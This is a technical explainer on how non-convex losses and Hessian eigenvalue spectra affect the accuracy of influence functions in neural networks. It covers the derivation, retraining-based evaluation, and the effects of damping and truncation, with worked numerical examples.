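# Non-convexity, Hessian eigenvalues and the accuracy of influence functions

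## What an influence function computes and where convexity is assumed

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples counted for slightly more or less during training. Researchers use these estimates to trace a prediction back to the data behind it, find mislabelled examples and study data poisoning. Deleting the example and retraining gives the same information directly, but this is slow for one example and impractical for a million. An influence function needs only the trained model and the training loss's gradient, which holds its first derivatives, and Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives.

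The textbook derivation assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, which means roughly that it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The training loss of a deep neural network is not strictly convex. Since 2021, researchers have disagreed about how much this harms influence estimates and whether the eigenvalues of the Hessian (the curvatures of the loss along particular directions) predict the harm. Part of the confusion arises because the derivation relies on convexity less than its usual statement suggests.

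The method comes from robust statistics. Hammoudeh and Lowd recount in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) that a single outlier can pull a least-squares regression line arbitrarily far from the rest of the data, and statisticians wanted to find such points without refitting the line once per point. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), Hampel studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (1977), Cook gave a measure of what each data point contributes to a least-squares fit. Koh and Liang applied the idea to modern machine learning, including neural networks, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), and showed how to compute influence without writing out the full Hessian. They note that most earlier experiments were small, such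 as one from 1980 with 24 data points and 10 parameters.

### Gradient, Hessian and eigenvalues

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on an example $z$, a measure of how badly the model does on it. The training loss is the average over the $n$ training examples,

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta),$$

and training is a search for parameters that make it small.

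We can picture $R$ as the height of a landscape over the space of parameters. The gradient $\nabla R$ lists the slope in each parameter. A point is stationary if every slope is zero, as at the bottom of a valley, a summit or a mountain pass. Distinguishing these cases requires the Hessian, whose entries record how each slope changes as each parameter moves. Every Hessian has a set of mutually perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors. A small step along an eigenvector changes the slope in that direction only, and the eigenvalue is the rate of that change, which is the curvature of the landscape in that direction.

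The function $R(a,b)=2a^2+\tfrac12 b^2$ is shaped like a bowl. Its Hessian has eigenvalue 4 along $a$ and 1 along $b$, so the bowl curves four times as sharply along $a$ as along $b$. Without the $b^2$ term, the bowl becomes a trough that is flat along $b$, where the eigenvalue is 0. If the term is $-\tfrac12 b^2$ instead, the eigenvalue along $b$ is −1 and the origin is a saddle point.

A matrix is positive definite when all its eigenvalues are above zero. If the Hessian is positive definite at a stationary point, that point is a strict local minimum, which means it is lower than every other point nearby. The Hessian also has an inverse in this case. Inverting it means dividing by each eigenvalue, so the inverse doesn't exist if any eigenvalue is zero.

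### The derivation

Koh and Liang reach the formula by expanding a condition in a series; differentiating the same condition is quicker and gives the same result. Suppose training has ended at $\hat\theta$, the minimum of $R$. Add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to one example $z$, and let $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ be the minimum of the new objective:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_\theta\,\bigl[R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)\bigr].$$

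Calling $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ "the minimum" assumes that there is only one. If there are several, $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ is not a function of $\varepsilon$, so its derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ is undefined.

At a minimum the slope is zero, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

For $\varepsilon=0$ this reads $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$, which holds only if training really did converge.

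Now differentiate with respect to $\varepsilon$. The parameters themselves move with $\varepsilon$, so the chain rule brings in second derivatives, and the loss had better have some:

$$\bigl[\nabla^2R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)\bigr]\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

Set $\varepsilon=0$ and write $H$ for the Hessian of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. If $H$ is invertible, the equation has a solution for the parameter change:

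$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Koh and Liang credit this formula to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). Giving an example extra weight pushes the parameters in proportion to the gradient of its loss. The inverse Hessian converts this push into movement, which is larger in directions of low curvature than in directions of high curvature.

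Usually the quantity of interest is a prediction and not the parameters. For the loss on a test example, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_\varepsilon)}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Removing $z$ altogether takes away its share of the average, which is $1/n$. So $\varepsilon=-1/n$, and the predicted effects of removal are

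$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),\qquad \Delta L(z_{\text{test}})\approx\frac1n\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Here the last assumption comes in, that the change is small. The derivative at $\varepsilon=0$ describes an infinitesimal change of weight, and $-1/n$ is not infinitesimal. (Some papers count the weight taken away instead of the weight added, which flips the sign of the two derivatives.)

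A toy case illustrates that last error. The model is a single number $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, trained on the values 1, 2, 3 and 6. The minimum is their mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1. For the example 6 the gradient is $3-6=-3$, so the formula predicts that removing it shifts $\theta$ by $-3/4$, to 2.25. The true new mean is 2. On a test example at 4, the formula predicts that the loss rises by 0.75, but it actually rises by 1.5. The estimate is well off even though the loss is convex, because removing a quarter of the data is not a small change. The predicted shift in this model is always $(n-1)/n$ of the true one. With 55,000 examples, the number Koh and Liang used for a classifier of handwritten digits, the difference would be negligible.

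### Global convexity and strict local minima

Most of these conditions may not hold for deep networks. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that over-parametrised networks have more than one optimum and that training typically stops at parameters that are neither optimal nor stationary. At such parameters, the Hessian is singular (some eigenvalues are zero) or indefinite (some are positive and some negative).

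| Condition | Where the derivation uses it | In a deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Unique minimum | To make $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ a function of $\varepsilon$ | There are many minima |
| Convergence | To set $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$ | Training usually stops earlier |
| Invertible Hessian | To solve for the parameter change | Zero eigenvalues are common |
| Small change | To go from the derivative to an actual removal | Plausible for one example among thousands, less so for a large group |

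The fifth condition is that the loss must have second derivatives, which is easier to deal with than the others. Koh and Liang tried the formula on a classifier whose loss has a kink and found that it greatly overestimated the effect of removing training points. When they computed influence on a slightly smoothed version of the same loss, the predictions became accurate.

A function is strictly convex when the straight line between any two points of its graph lies above the graph everywhere in between. Such a function has at most one minimum, but its Hessian there may not be positive definite. For example, $\theta^4$ is strictly convex, yet its second derivative at the minimum is zero. Koh and Liang therefore also assume that the Hessian is positive definite. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) assumes strong convexity, which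 keeps every eigenvalue of the Hessian above a fixed positive number.

These conditions concern the whole loss landscape, but the derivation uses only the loss near $\hat\theta$, so other minima elsewhere don't affect it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) calls it a prevalent misconception that influence functions apply only to convex losses. Its argument uses the implicit function theorem. If the gradient vanishes at $\hat\theta$ and the Hessian there is invertible, then for small enough $\varepsilon$ a single stationary point moves smoothly from $\hat\theta$, at exactly the rate in the formula. If the Hessian is also positive definite, that point remains a local minimum, because the Hessian's eigenvalues change continuously and so stay positive for small enough $\varepsilon$.

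For example, $R(\theta)=(\theta^2-1)^2$ has minima at −1 and +1, with a local maximum between them. The second derivative is 8 at both minima, so if we add a tilt $\varepsilon\theta$, the formula predicts that each minimum moves left by $\varepsilon/8$. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, it predicts that the right-hand minimum is at 0.9375, and the true position is about 0.930. The prediction is good even though the function is not convex. But the same tilt makes the left-hand minimum the lower of the two, and a training run that starts afresh may well end there, almost two units away. The formula does not account for that possibility. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.54, the right-hand minimum disappears.

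Global convexity links the minimum near the old parameters to the minimum that a new training run would find. A strict local minimum is enough to predict the first, but it does not guarantee that a new training run would reach it.

Large networks often lack even a strict local minimum. A network with more parameters than training examples can have a continuous set of equally good solutions, along which the loss has zero curvature. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that the solution then has no unique response to a change in a training example's weight. Mlodozeniec and colleagues nevertheless prove a version of the formula for flat minima under further conditions.

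### Retraining as the ground truth

Researchers usually check an influence estimate by leave-one-out retraining, which means removing one example, training again, and comparing the actual change in test loss with the predicted change. Retraining from the original initialization (a cold start) and from the already trained parameters (a warm start) gives the same result if the loss is strongly convex, but can give different results if it is non-convex, as in a neural network. Bae and colleagues argue that the warm start is the more natural comparison for the influence formula, because the formula is an approximation around $\hat\theta$.

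Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a convolutional network with just 2,616 parameters. The network had not converged and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they first added 0.01 to every eigenvalue, a step called damping. They then took the 100 training examples with the largest estimated influence on a test example, removed each in turn and retrained from the existing parameters (a warm start) for 30,000 steps. Predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, lower than the near-perfect match they saw on logistic regression but respectable for a case the theory doesn't cover.

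Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line. Spearman correlation first replaces the numbers by their ranks, so it registers only whether the order agrees. Suppose the estimates and the measured changes in test loss for five removed examples, in thousandths, come out like this:

| Removed example | Estimated change | Measured change | Estimated rank | Measured rank |
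|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | −1 | −3 | 5 | 5 |

Without ties, the Spearman correlation of $m$ pairs is $1-6\sum d^2/(m(m^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between the two ranks in a pair. Here only B and C have swapped places, so $\sum d^2=2$ and the correlation is $1-12/120=0.9$. The Pearson correlation of the same numbers is lower, about 0.80, because the measured effect of A is an outlier. Multiplying every estimate by ten would change neither correlation, so neither can detect an error of scale. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that estimates from approximate Hessians often correlate well with retraining but miss the size of the change by a large factor.

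Many recent evaluations remove many examples at once. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced for comparing attribution methods in general. The evaluator draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records its output on a test example. The attribution method predicts the output for each subset by summing its scores for the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predictions and recorded outputs across the subsets, averaged over test examples. Park and colleagues estimate that this requires training 100 to 500 models. Summing the scores is natural for influence functions because a first-order formula is linear in the example weights, but removing many examples at once tests the small-change assumption more severely. Park and colleagues left out half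 the data each time, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues left out a tenth.

Retraining gives a noisy measure of influence, since two runs on the same subset with different random seeds produce different models. Evaluators therefore train several times per subset and average the results, as in *Better Hessians Matter* (2025). Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculated how much noise remains after averaging. Let $\lambda$ be the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. With $k$ seeds per subset, the Pearson version of the LDS is divided by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/k}$. (The Spearman version differed from it by at most about 0.02 in their experiments.) For a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, they estimated a median $\lambda$ of 3.43. With five seeds, a common choice, an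 attribution method that would score 0.50 without seed noise then scores about 0.39. For two language models, $\lambda$ was 0.19 and 0.39, and with five seeds the same method would lose no more than 0.02. A lower LDS on the image classifier than on the language models could therefore come from retraining noise alone, even if the influence estimates were equally good.

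## The Hessian eigenvalues of trained networks

The influence formula multiplies a gradient by the inverse Hessian, which exists only if no eigenvalue is zero. In trained networks, nearly all eigenvalues are very close to zero, and a few are far larger. Some eigenvalues are usually negative because training stopped short of a minimum.

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed every eigenvalue for networks small enough to allow it. When they trained a network to separate two clouds of points in the plane, two eigenvalues stood well apart from the rest, and adding hidden units only increased the concentration around zero. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, extended the experiment to up to 50 clouds, each its own class. In their main example the number of large eigenvalues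 equalled the number of classes, though in some other runs the count depended on the threshold they chose for "large". They call the eigenvalues near zero the bulk and the large ones outliers.

### Measuring eigenvalues without the matrix

For larger networks, even storing the Hessian is impractical. In *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019) estimated that the Hessian of their image classifier, which has 3.3 million parameters and is small by current standards, would take about 20 terabytes to store.

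Fortunately, most methods need only the product of the Hessian with a vector $v$. If $g(\theta)$ is the gradient and $v$ is held fixed, then

$$\nabla_\theta\bigl(g(\theta)^\top v\bigr)=Hv,$$

so differentiating one number, $g^\top v$, gives the product directly. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, a software package for such measurements, put the cost at that of one ordinary gradient calculation.

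Power iteration uses this product to find the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value, which may be negative early in training. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by $H$, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each round scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by the matching eigenvalue, so the component scaled the most soon dominates. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and the two components start equal, their ratio after five rounds is 1,024 to 1. The eigenvalue is then $v^\top Hv$, where $v$ is the final vector.

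The Lanczos method uses the same products to compute the vectors $v, Hv, H^2v,\dots$ and combines them into a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of $H$, most accurately at the two ends of the spectrum. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, ran 90 steps from each of several random vectors, replaced each approximate eigenvalue with a narrow bell curve and averaged these curves into a smooth histogram. On a network with 15,910 parameters, where they could also calculate the exact spectrum, the two results were almost identical. For ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, running the method from a single starting vector took about half as long as training the model.

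Ghorbani and colleagues smooth the eigenvalues with bell curves whose standard deviation is about 0.003, so their histogram can't show whether an eigenvalue "near zero" is 0 or 0.001. Influence functions use the inverse of the Hessian, which doesn't exist if any eigenvalue is 0. If an eigenvalue is 0.001, the inverse multiplies by 1,000 in the direction of its eigenvector.

Automatic differentiation can also miss curvature. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A unit's second derivative is zero on both sides of its kink, but the kinks fall in different places for different inputs, so the average over many inputs is a smooth curve. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026, not the 2016 paper of the same title) gives a one-parameter example in which the averaged function has a second derivative of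 about 0.4 at its midpoint, while automatic differentiation returns 0.

### Spectra of larger networks

Researchers used these methods to confirm the bulk and the outliers in networks of realistic size. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (Papyan, 2018) reports both in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters.

| Network | Training data | Measurement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
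| VGG11 | Several image datasets | About as many outliers as classes | Papyan |
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | More than 99.99% of eigenvalues close to zero | Ghorbani and colleagues |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Largest eigenvalue about 150 | Yao and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | Negative eigenvalues almost equal to the positive ones in total size (0.434 against 0.449) | Ghorbani and colleagues |

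Fewer than 50 of ResNet-32's roughly 460,000 Hessian eigenvalues, one per parameter, were clearly different from zero. The distance between these outliers and the bulk depends on the architecture. Ghorbani and colleagues found that it was much larger in networks without batch normalization, a common step that standardizes the signals inside a network during training.

Large negative eigenvalues dominate the spectrum before training, but in ResNet-32 they had disappeared after 400 steps, less than 1% of the run. Small negative eigenvalues last much longer. In 2017, Sagun and colleagues still found some well after the loss had stopped falling noticeably, though they were orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers. The last row of the table shows a different result for ImageNet. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that the earlier result reflects small datasets, which a network can fit perfectly.

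### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the residual

Splitting the Hessian in two shows why the fit matters. Consider a network with a single output $f(\theta)$ and a loss $\ell(f)$ on one example. Differentiating twice with the chain rule gives

$$\nabla^2\ell(f(\theta))=\ell''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top+\ell'(f)\,\nabla^2 f.$$

Averaging this over the training examples gives $H=G+R$, where the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ contains the terms with $\ell''$ and the residual $R$ contains the terms with $\ell'$. If the network were linear in its parameters, $\nabla^2f$ would be zero and only $G$ would remain.

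The curvature of $G$ along any direction $v$ is

$$v^\top Gv=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell''(f_i)\,(v^\top\nabla f_i)^2.$$

The usual losses are convex in the network's output, though not in its parameters, so $\ell''$ is never negative and neither is this sum. Any negative eigenvalue of $H$ must therefore come from $R$, which *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) calls the "non-convex contribution".

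The residual shrinks as the network fits its examples, because each example's term in $R$ is multiplied by $\ell'$. For the squared error $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, that factor is $f-y$, the error on the example. If the network fits every example exactly, $R$ is zero and $H=G$. For cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, the factor is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, so it approaches zero only as the predicted probability of the true label approaches one.

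A network with two parameters and one training example can show this. Let the output be $f=ab$ and the target 1, so the loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. When $a=b$, the Hessian's eigenvectors point along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$.

| $a=b$ | Error $ab-1$ | Eigenvalue along $(1,1)$ | Eigenvalue along $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 2.63 | −0.21 |
| 1.01 | 0.02 | 2.06 | −0.02 |
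| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Close to the minimum, the Hessian has one large eigenvalue and one small one, which can be negative until the fit is exact. In larger networks, negative eigenvalues also shrink toward zero as the fit improves. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) predicted that the sum of the negative eigenvalues would be proportional to the training loss and confirmed this experimentally.

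Researchers disagree about whether $R$ is small enough to ignore. In 2017 Sagun and colleagues argued that $R$ is negligible late in training if the factors $\ell'$ are uncorrelated with the network's second derivatives. Papyan found that $R$ was never negligible compared with $G$ and was sometimes larger. In VGG11 trained on handwritten digits, the outliers appeared only in $G$, while most of the bulk of the training Hessian came from $R$. The two results are compatible if $R$ is small compared with the outliers but large compared with the rest of the spectrum. Replacing $H$ with $G$ would then change the largest eigenvalues little but substantially change those near zero, where the inverse is most sensitive.

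Directions of negative curvature also don't last. Alain and colleagues took the most negative eigenvector at step 2,500 and found that the curvature along it was often positive at other times in the same run. The curvature along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues stayed high throughout. They also compared the true loss with the Hessian's quadratic approximation. Along the top eigenvector the approximation was acceptable even for large steps, but along the most negative one it soon failed as the step grew. The best step length was close to the inverse of the eigenvalue for positive eigenvalues and unrelated to it for negative ones. These results come from small networks, but they are a reason for caution with influence functions, which also divide by the eigenvalue.

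### Why most eigenvalues are near zero

The simplest explanation for zero eigenvalues is that the network has more parameters than training examples. With one output per example, each example adds curvature to $G$ only in the direction of its gradient $\nabla f_i$. So $N$ examples give $G$ at most $N$ non-zero eigenvalues, and if there are $M$ parameters, at least $M-N$ eigenvalues are zero.

This explains few of the near-zero eigenvalues. A classifier with ten classes gets up to nine directions per example, because its ten probabilities must add up to one. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 therefore allow up to 450,000 non-zero eigenvalues, and ResNet-32 has 460,000 parameters. Only about 2% of the eigenvalues of $G$ therefore have to be zero, yet Ghorbani and colleagues found that more than 99.99% of the Hessian's were close to zero. Redundant data may account for some of the difference.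 Sagun and colleagues point out that if the examples of a class resemble one another, they contribute nearly the same directions, which would also explain why there are about as many outliers as classes. But Arjevani objects that the bulk persists even when examples far outnumber parameters, and also when $R$ is too large to ignore.

Symmetries are another cause of zero curvature. In the toy network, doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the output $ab$ unchanged, so rescalings of this kind move the parameters along a curve of constant loss. At the minimum, the curvature in that direction, $(1,-1)$, is zero. Away from the minimum, it can be nonzero, as the table's other rows show. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (Yang and Ziyin, 2025) derives general equations that express the curvature along a symmetry direction in terms of first derivatives. It also covers discrete symmetries,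 such as swapping two hidden units, where the constraints hold only at parameters that the swap leaves unchanged.

One symmetry does produce zero eigenvalues at every point of the loss landscape. A classifier trained with cross-entropy converts a score for each class into probabilities, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Arjevani shows that a network with a fully connected final layer therefore always has at least as many zero eigenvalues as that layer has inputs. The textbook derivation requires an invertible Hessian, which such a network never has. A penalty on the size of the weights can remove these zeros because it adds curvature in every direction.

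Exact symmetries of this kind are too few to account for all the near-zero eigenvalues in the bulk. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, attribute the rest to approximate symmetries. Without its ReLU units, a network would only multiply its input by one weight matrix after another, so inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers would leave the output unchanged. This gives a huge number of flat directions. ReLU units break most of these symmetries, but only weakly. When Kühn and Rosenow gradually introduced the nonlinearity into a small model, most of the zero eigenvalues grew in proportion to the square of the nonlinearity's strength and stayed small.

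They then trained a network with 410,880 parameters on CIFAR-10 and counted the directions that its linear counterpart predicts:

| Kind of direction | Number |
|---|---|
| Symmetries of the linear network | 383,232 |
| Directions that matter only for inputs with very little variance | 26,748 |
| Directions with substantial curvature | 900 |

The eigenvectors of the actual ReLU network fit this division. Apart from nine outliers, the 900 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues had almost no overlap with the predicted flat directions, whereas a random vector would lie almost entirely within them. The match was this sharp only because Kühn and Rosenow had rescaled the input data to separate the last two groups; with the original data, the boundary was blurred. The network was also fully connected and reached only 53% accuracy, so it is unclear whether the same count works for a large modern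 model.

Arjevani has a different explanation, also based on broken symmetry. He compares the network with a slightly altered version, for example one without the biases in its final layer, whose Hessian has large groups of exactly equal eigenvalues. Undoing the alteration splits each group into a cluster. For data with $k$ classes, one group of $k-1$ equal eigenvalues becomes $k-1$ outliers, close to the number that Sagun and colleagues counted. The relevant symmetries come partly from the data. For example, exchanging two input coordinates may leave the distribution unchanged. Arjevani concludes that continuous symmetries of the weights usually account for a vanishing share of the null space, the set of directions with zero curvature. This doesn't contradict Kühn and Rosenow, because they count approximate symmetries, while Arjevani counts exact symmetries of the ReLU network.

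Moving along the flat directions can take a network's parameters far from their trained values. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, moved the weights of trained networks along directions of near-zero curvature, correcting small changes in the output and recalculating the directions as they went. In recurrent networks trained on a memory task, this produced very different internal dynamics while the networks still solved the task. So the trained parameters are one point in a large connected set of solutions.

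### What changes the largest eigenvalue

The training step size limits how large the top eigenvalue can become. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature $\lambda$, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the bottom by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. The distance shrinks only if $\lambda<2/\eta$, so a step size of 0.01 limits the curvature to 200. At higher curvature, every step overshoots by more than the one before. *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape* (2022) likewise gives each eigenvalue its own maximum step size.

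Networks often train at this limit. Cohen and colleagues reported in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) that, under gradient descent on the full dataset, the largest eigenvalue tends to rise until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then stays near that value. In such runs the largest eigenvalue may depend more on the step size than on the network or its data.

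But a lower learning rate doesn't always mean a larger eigenvalue. When Ghorbani and colleagues trained ResNet-32 on small batches, its large eigenvalues shrank after they lowered the learning rate. The cross-entropy loss may explain this. With two classes, $\ell''$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class, and it falls from 0.09 at $p=0.9$ to about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. A network that becomes more confident after the learning rate drops would therefore have a smaller $G$. The largest eigenvalues are otherwise fairly stable over time. In the runs of Alain and colleagues, they levelled off after the early part of training.

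Studies disagree about whether the largest Hessian eigenvalue grows with network width. Sagun and colleagues reported in 2016 that the outliers stay the same as a network grows, and later authors cite them for the claim that width does not increase the largest eigenvalue. Their 2017 follow-up supports this claim. It trained networks of 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units on 1,000 handwritten digits and found nearly identical largest eigenvalues. Later measurements, including some made alongside tests of influence accuracy, found that the largest eigenvalue did grow with width. The early networks were tiny, and the four in the 2017 study were trained with the same step size $\eta$. If their largest eigenvalues had reached the limit of $2/\eta$, they would have matched regardless of width, but nobody seems to have checked whether they reached it.

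The effect of an architectural change on the eigenvalues can depend on the network's depth. Yao and colleagues removed batch normalization from ResNets of different depths and tracked the sum of all eigenvalues. In ResNet-32 the sum rose from 2,000 in the standard network to about 10,000. In the shallower ResNet-20 the sum fell, and the largest eigenvalue dropped from 150 to 100. Removing the shortcuts between layers slightly increased the eigenvalues at every depth they tried, but Ghorbani and colleagues found that removing them from ResNet-32 made the eigenvalues smaller.

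The largest eigenvalues also depend on the data and the batch size. When Sagun and colleagues made their two clouds of points overlap more, the top two eigenvalues grew by much more than they vary between random initializations. In the 2017 experiments, training with batches of 512 examples produced larger outliers than training with batches of 10 at the same learning rate. The evidence on dataset size mostly concerns the bulk. Papyan found that more examples bring two parts of the bulk of $G$ closer together, but this does not establish how the largest eigenvalue changes.

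Comparing largest eigenvalues across networks is risky because networks that compute the same function can have very different ones. The toy network outputs 1 both at $a=b=1$, where its largest eigenvalue is 2, and at $a=10$, $b=0.1$, where it is about 100.

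## How large, small and negative eigenvalues change an influence score

An influence score divides by the Hessian's eigenvalues, so large ones contribute little and those near zero can dominate. To see how much each one matters, split the score into one term per eigenvector. Every gradient is a sum of components along the eigenvectors $v_i$, which have length one here. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalue of $v_i$, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the components along $v_i$ of the training example's gradient and the test example's gradient. Since $H^{-1}v_i=v_i/\lambda_i$,

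$$\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=\sum_i\frac{a_ib_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

The factor $1/n$ in the predicted effect of removal is the same for every training example, so the sum alone is enough to compare their predicted effects.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 100, 1, 0.01 and −0.02, and both gradients have a component of 1 along every eigenvector. The table shows each eigenvector's contribution to the score without damping and with two different damping values.

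| Eigenvalue | No damping | Damping 0.01 | Damping 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 9.09 |
| −0.02 | −50 | −100 | 12.5 |
| Total | 51.01 | −49.00 | 22.51 |

Raising the largest eigenvalue from 100 to 1,000 lowers its contribution from 0.01 to 0.001, so the total falls by 0.009. Raising the third eigenvalue from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the total by 50, so in this example you could infer almost nothing about the score from the largest eigenvalue alone.

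### Damping and truncation

Damping adds a positive number $\delta$ to every eigenvalue, so the multiplier $1/\lambda_i$ becomes $1/(\lambda_i+\delta)$. The multiplier barely changes for eigenvalues much larger than $\delta$. Eigenvalues much closer to zero than $\delta$ all get a multiplier of about $1/\delta$, whatever their size or sign. If $\delta$ is far larger than the magnitude of every eigenvalue, the score is roughly the dot product of the two gradients divided by $\delta$, and curvature has almost no effect.

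A little damping can make an influence score worse. Damping of 0.01 moves the third eigenvalue away from zero, from 0.01 to 0.02, which halves its contribution. But it also moves the fourth closer to zero, from −0.02 to −0.01, which doubles its contribution, so the total changes sign. The total is about −964 at damping of 0.019 and about +1,033 at 0.021, and at exactly 0.02 the inverse doesn't exist. More damping shrinks the total steadily only above 0.02.

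Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, require the damping to exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue. Their reason is that the influence formula comes from minimizing a quadratic approximation of the loss around the trained parameters. For a step of length $t$ along one eigenvector, where the slope is $c$, the damped approximation changes by

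$$ct+\tfrac12(\lambda+\delta)t^2.$$

If $\lambda+\delta$ is positive, the parabola opens upward and has its minimum at $t=-c/(\lambda+\delta)$. If $\lambda+\delta$ is negative, the parabola opens downward and has no minimum. The formula still gives $t=-c/(\lambda+\delta)$, which is now where the parabola has its maximum.

The penalty $\tfrac12\delta t^2$ also keeps the step short enough for the quadratic approximation to be reasonable. The damped score therefore applies to a slightly different problem, in which the penalty pulls the parameters back toward their trained values. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) also supports this interpretation.

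Enough damping makes the problem solvable, but it doesn't recover a correct contribution for the direction with the negative eigenvalue. In the table, damping of 0.1 turns −50 into 12.5, a number that depends mostly on how far the damping exceeds 0.02. Many researchers avoid this problem by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it positive definite.

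A truncated pseudo-inverse keeps the multiplier $1/\lambda_i$ if the eigenvalue's absolute value is above a cut-off and sets it to zero otherwise. Negative eigenvalues with large enough absolute values therefore keep their negative multipliers. *Better Hessians Matter* used a cut-off of 0.0001 without damping, because damping would have distorted the differences between the Hessian approximations it compared.

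With truncation, the score can depend heavily on the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.0001, an eigenvalue just above it has a multiplier of almost 10,000, while one just below it has a multiplier of zero. In the worked example, that cut-off removes nothing and leaves the total at 51.01. Raising it to 0.015 removes only the third direction and gives −48.99, and raising it to 0.05 removes both small eigenvalues and gives 1.01. *Better Hessians Matter* did not vary this, so it is unclear how much its results depend on the cut-off.

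### Indirect effects of the largest eigenvalue

The largest eigenvalue can still affect a computed score, through the solver or through the choice of damping. Large networks rule out inverting the Hessian directly, so researchers often use an iterative solver. It starts from $x=0$ and repeats

$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha(H+\delta I)x+\alpha g,$$

where $g$ is a gradient and $\alpha$ a step size, until $x$ is close to the damped inverse times $g$. Each step multiplies the remaining error along an eigenvector by $1-\alpha(\lambda_i+\delta)$. As in gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue limits the step size. The version that Koh and Liang used has no step size, so they scale the loss down instead, which has the same effect.

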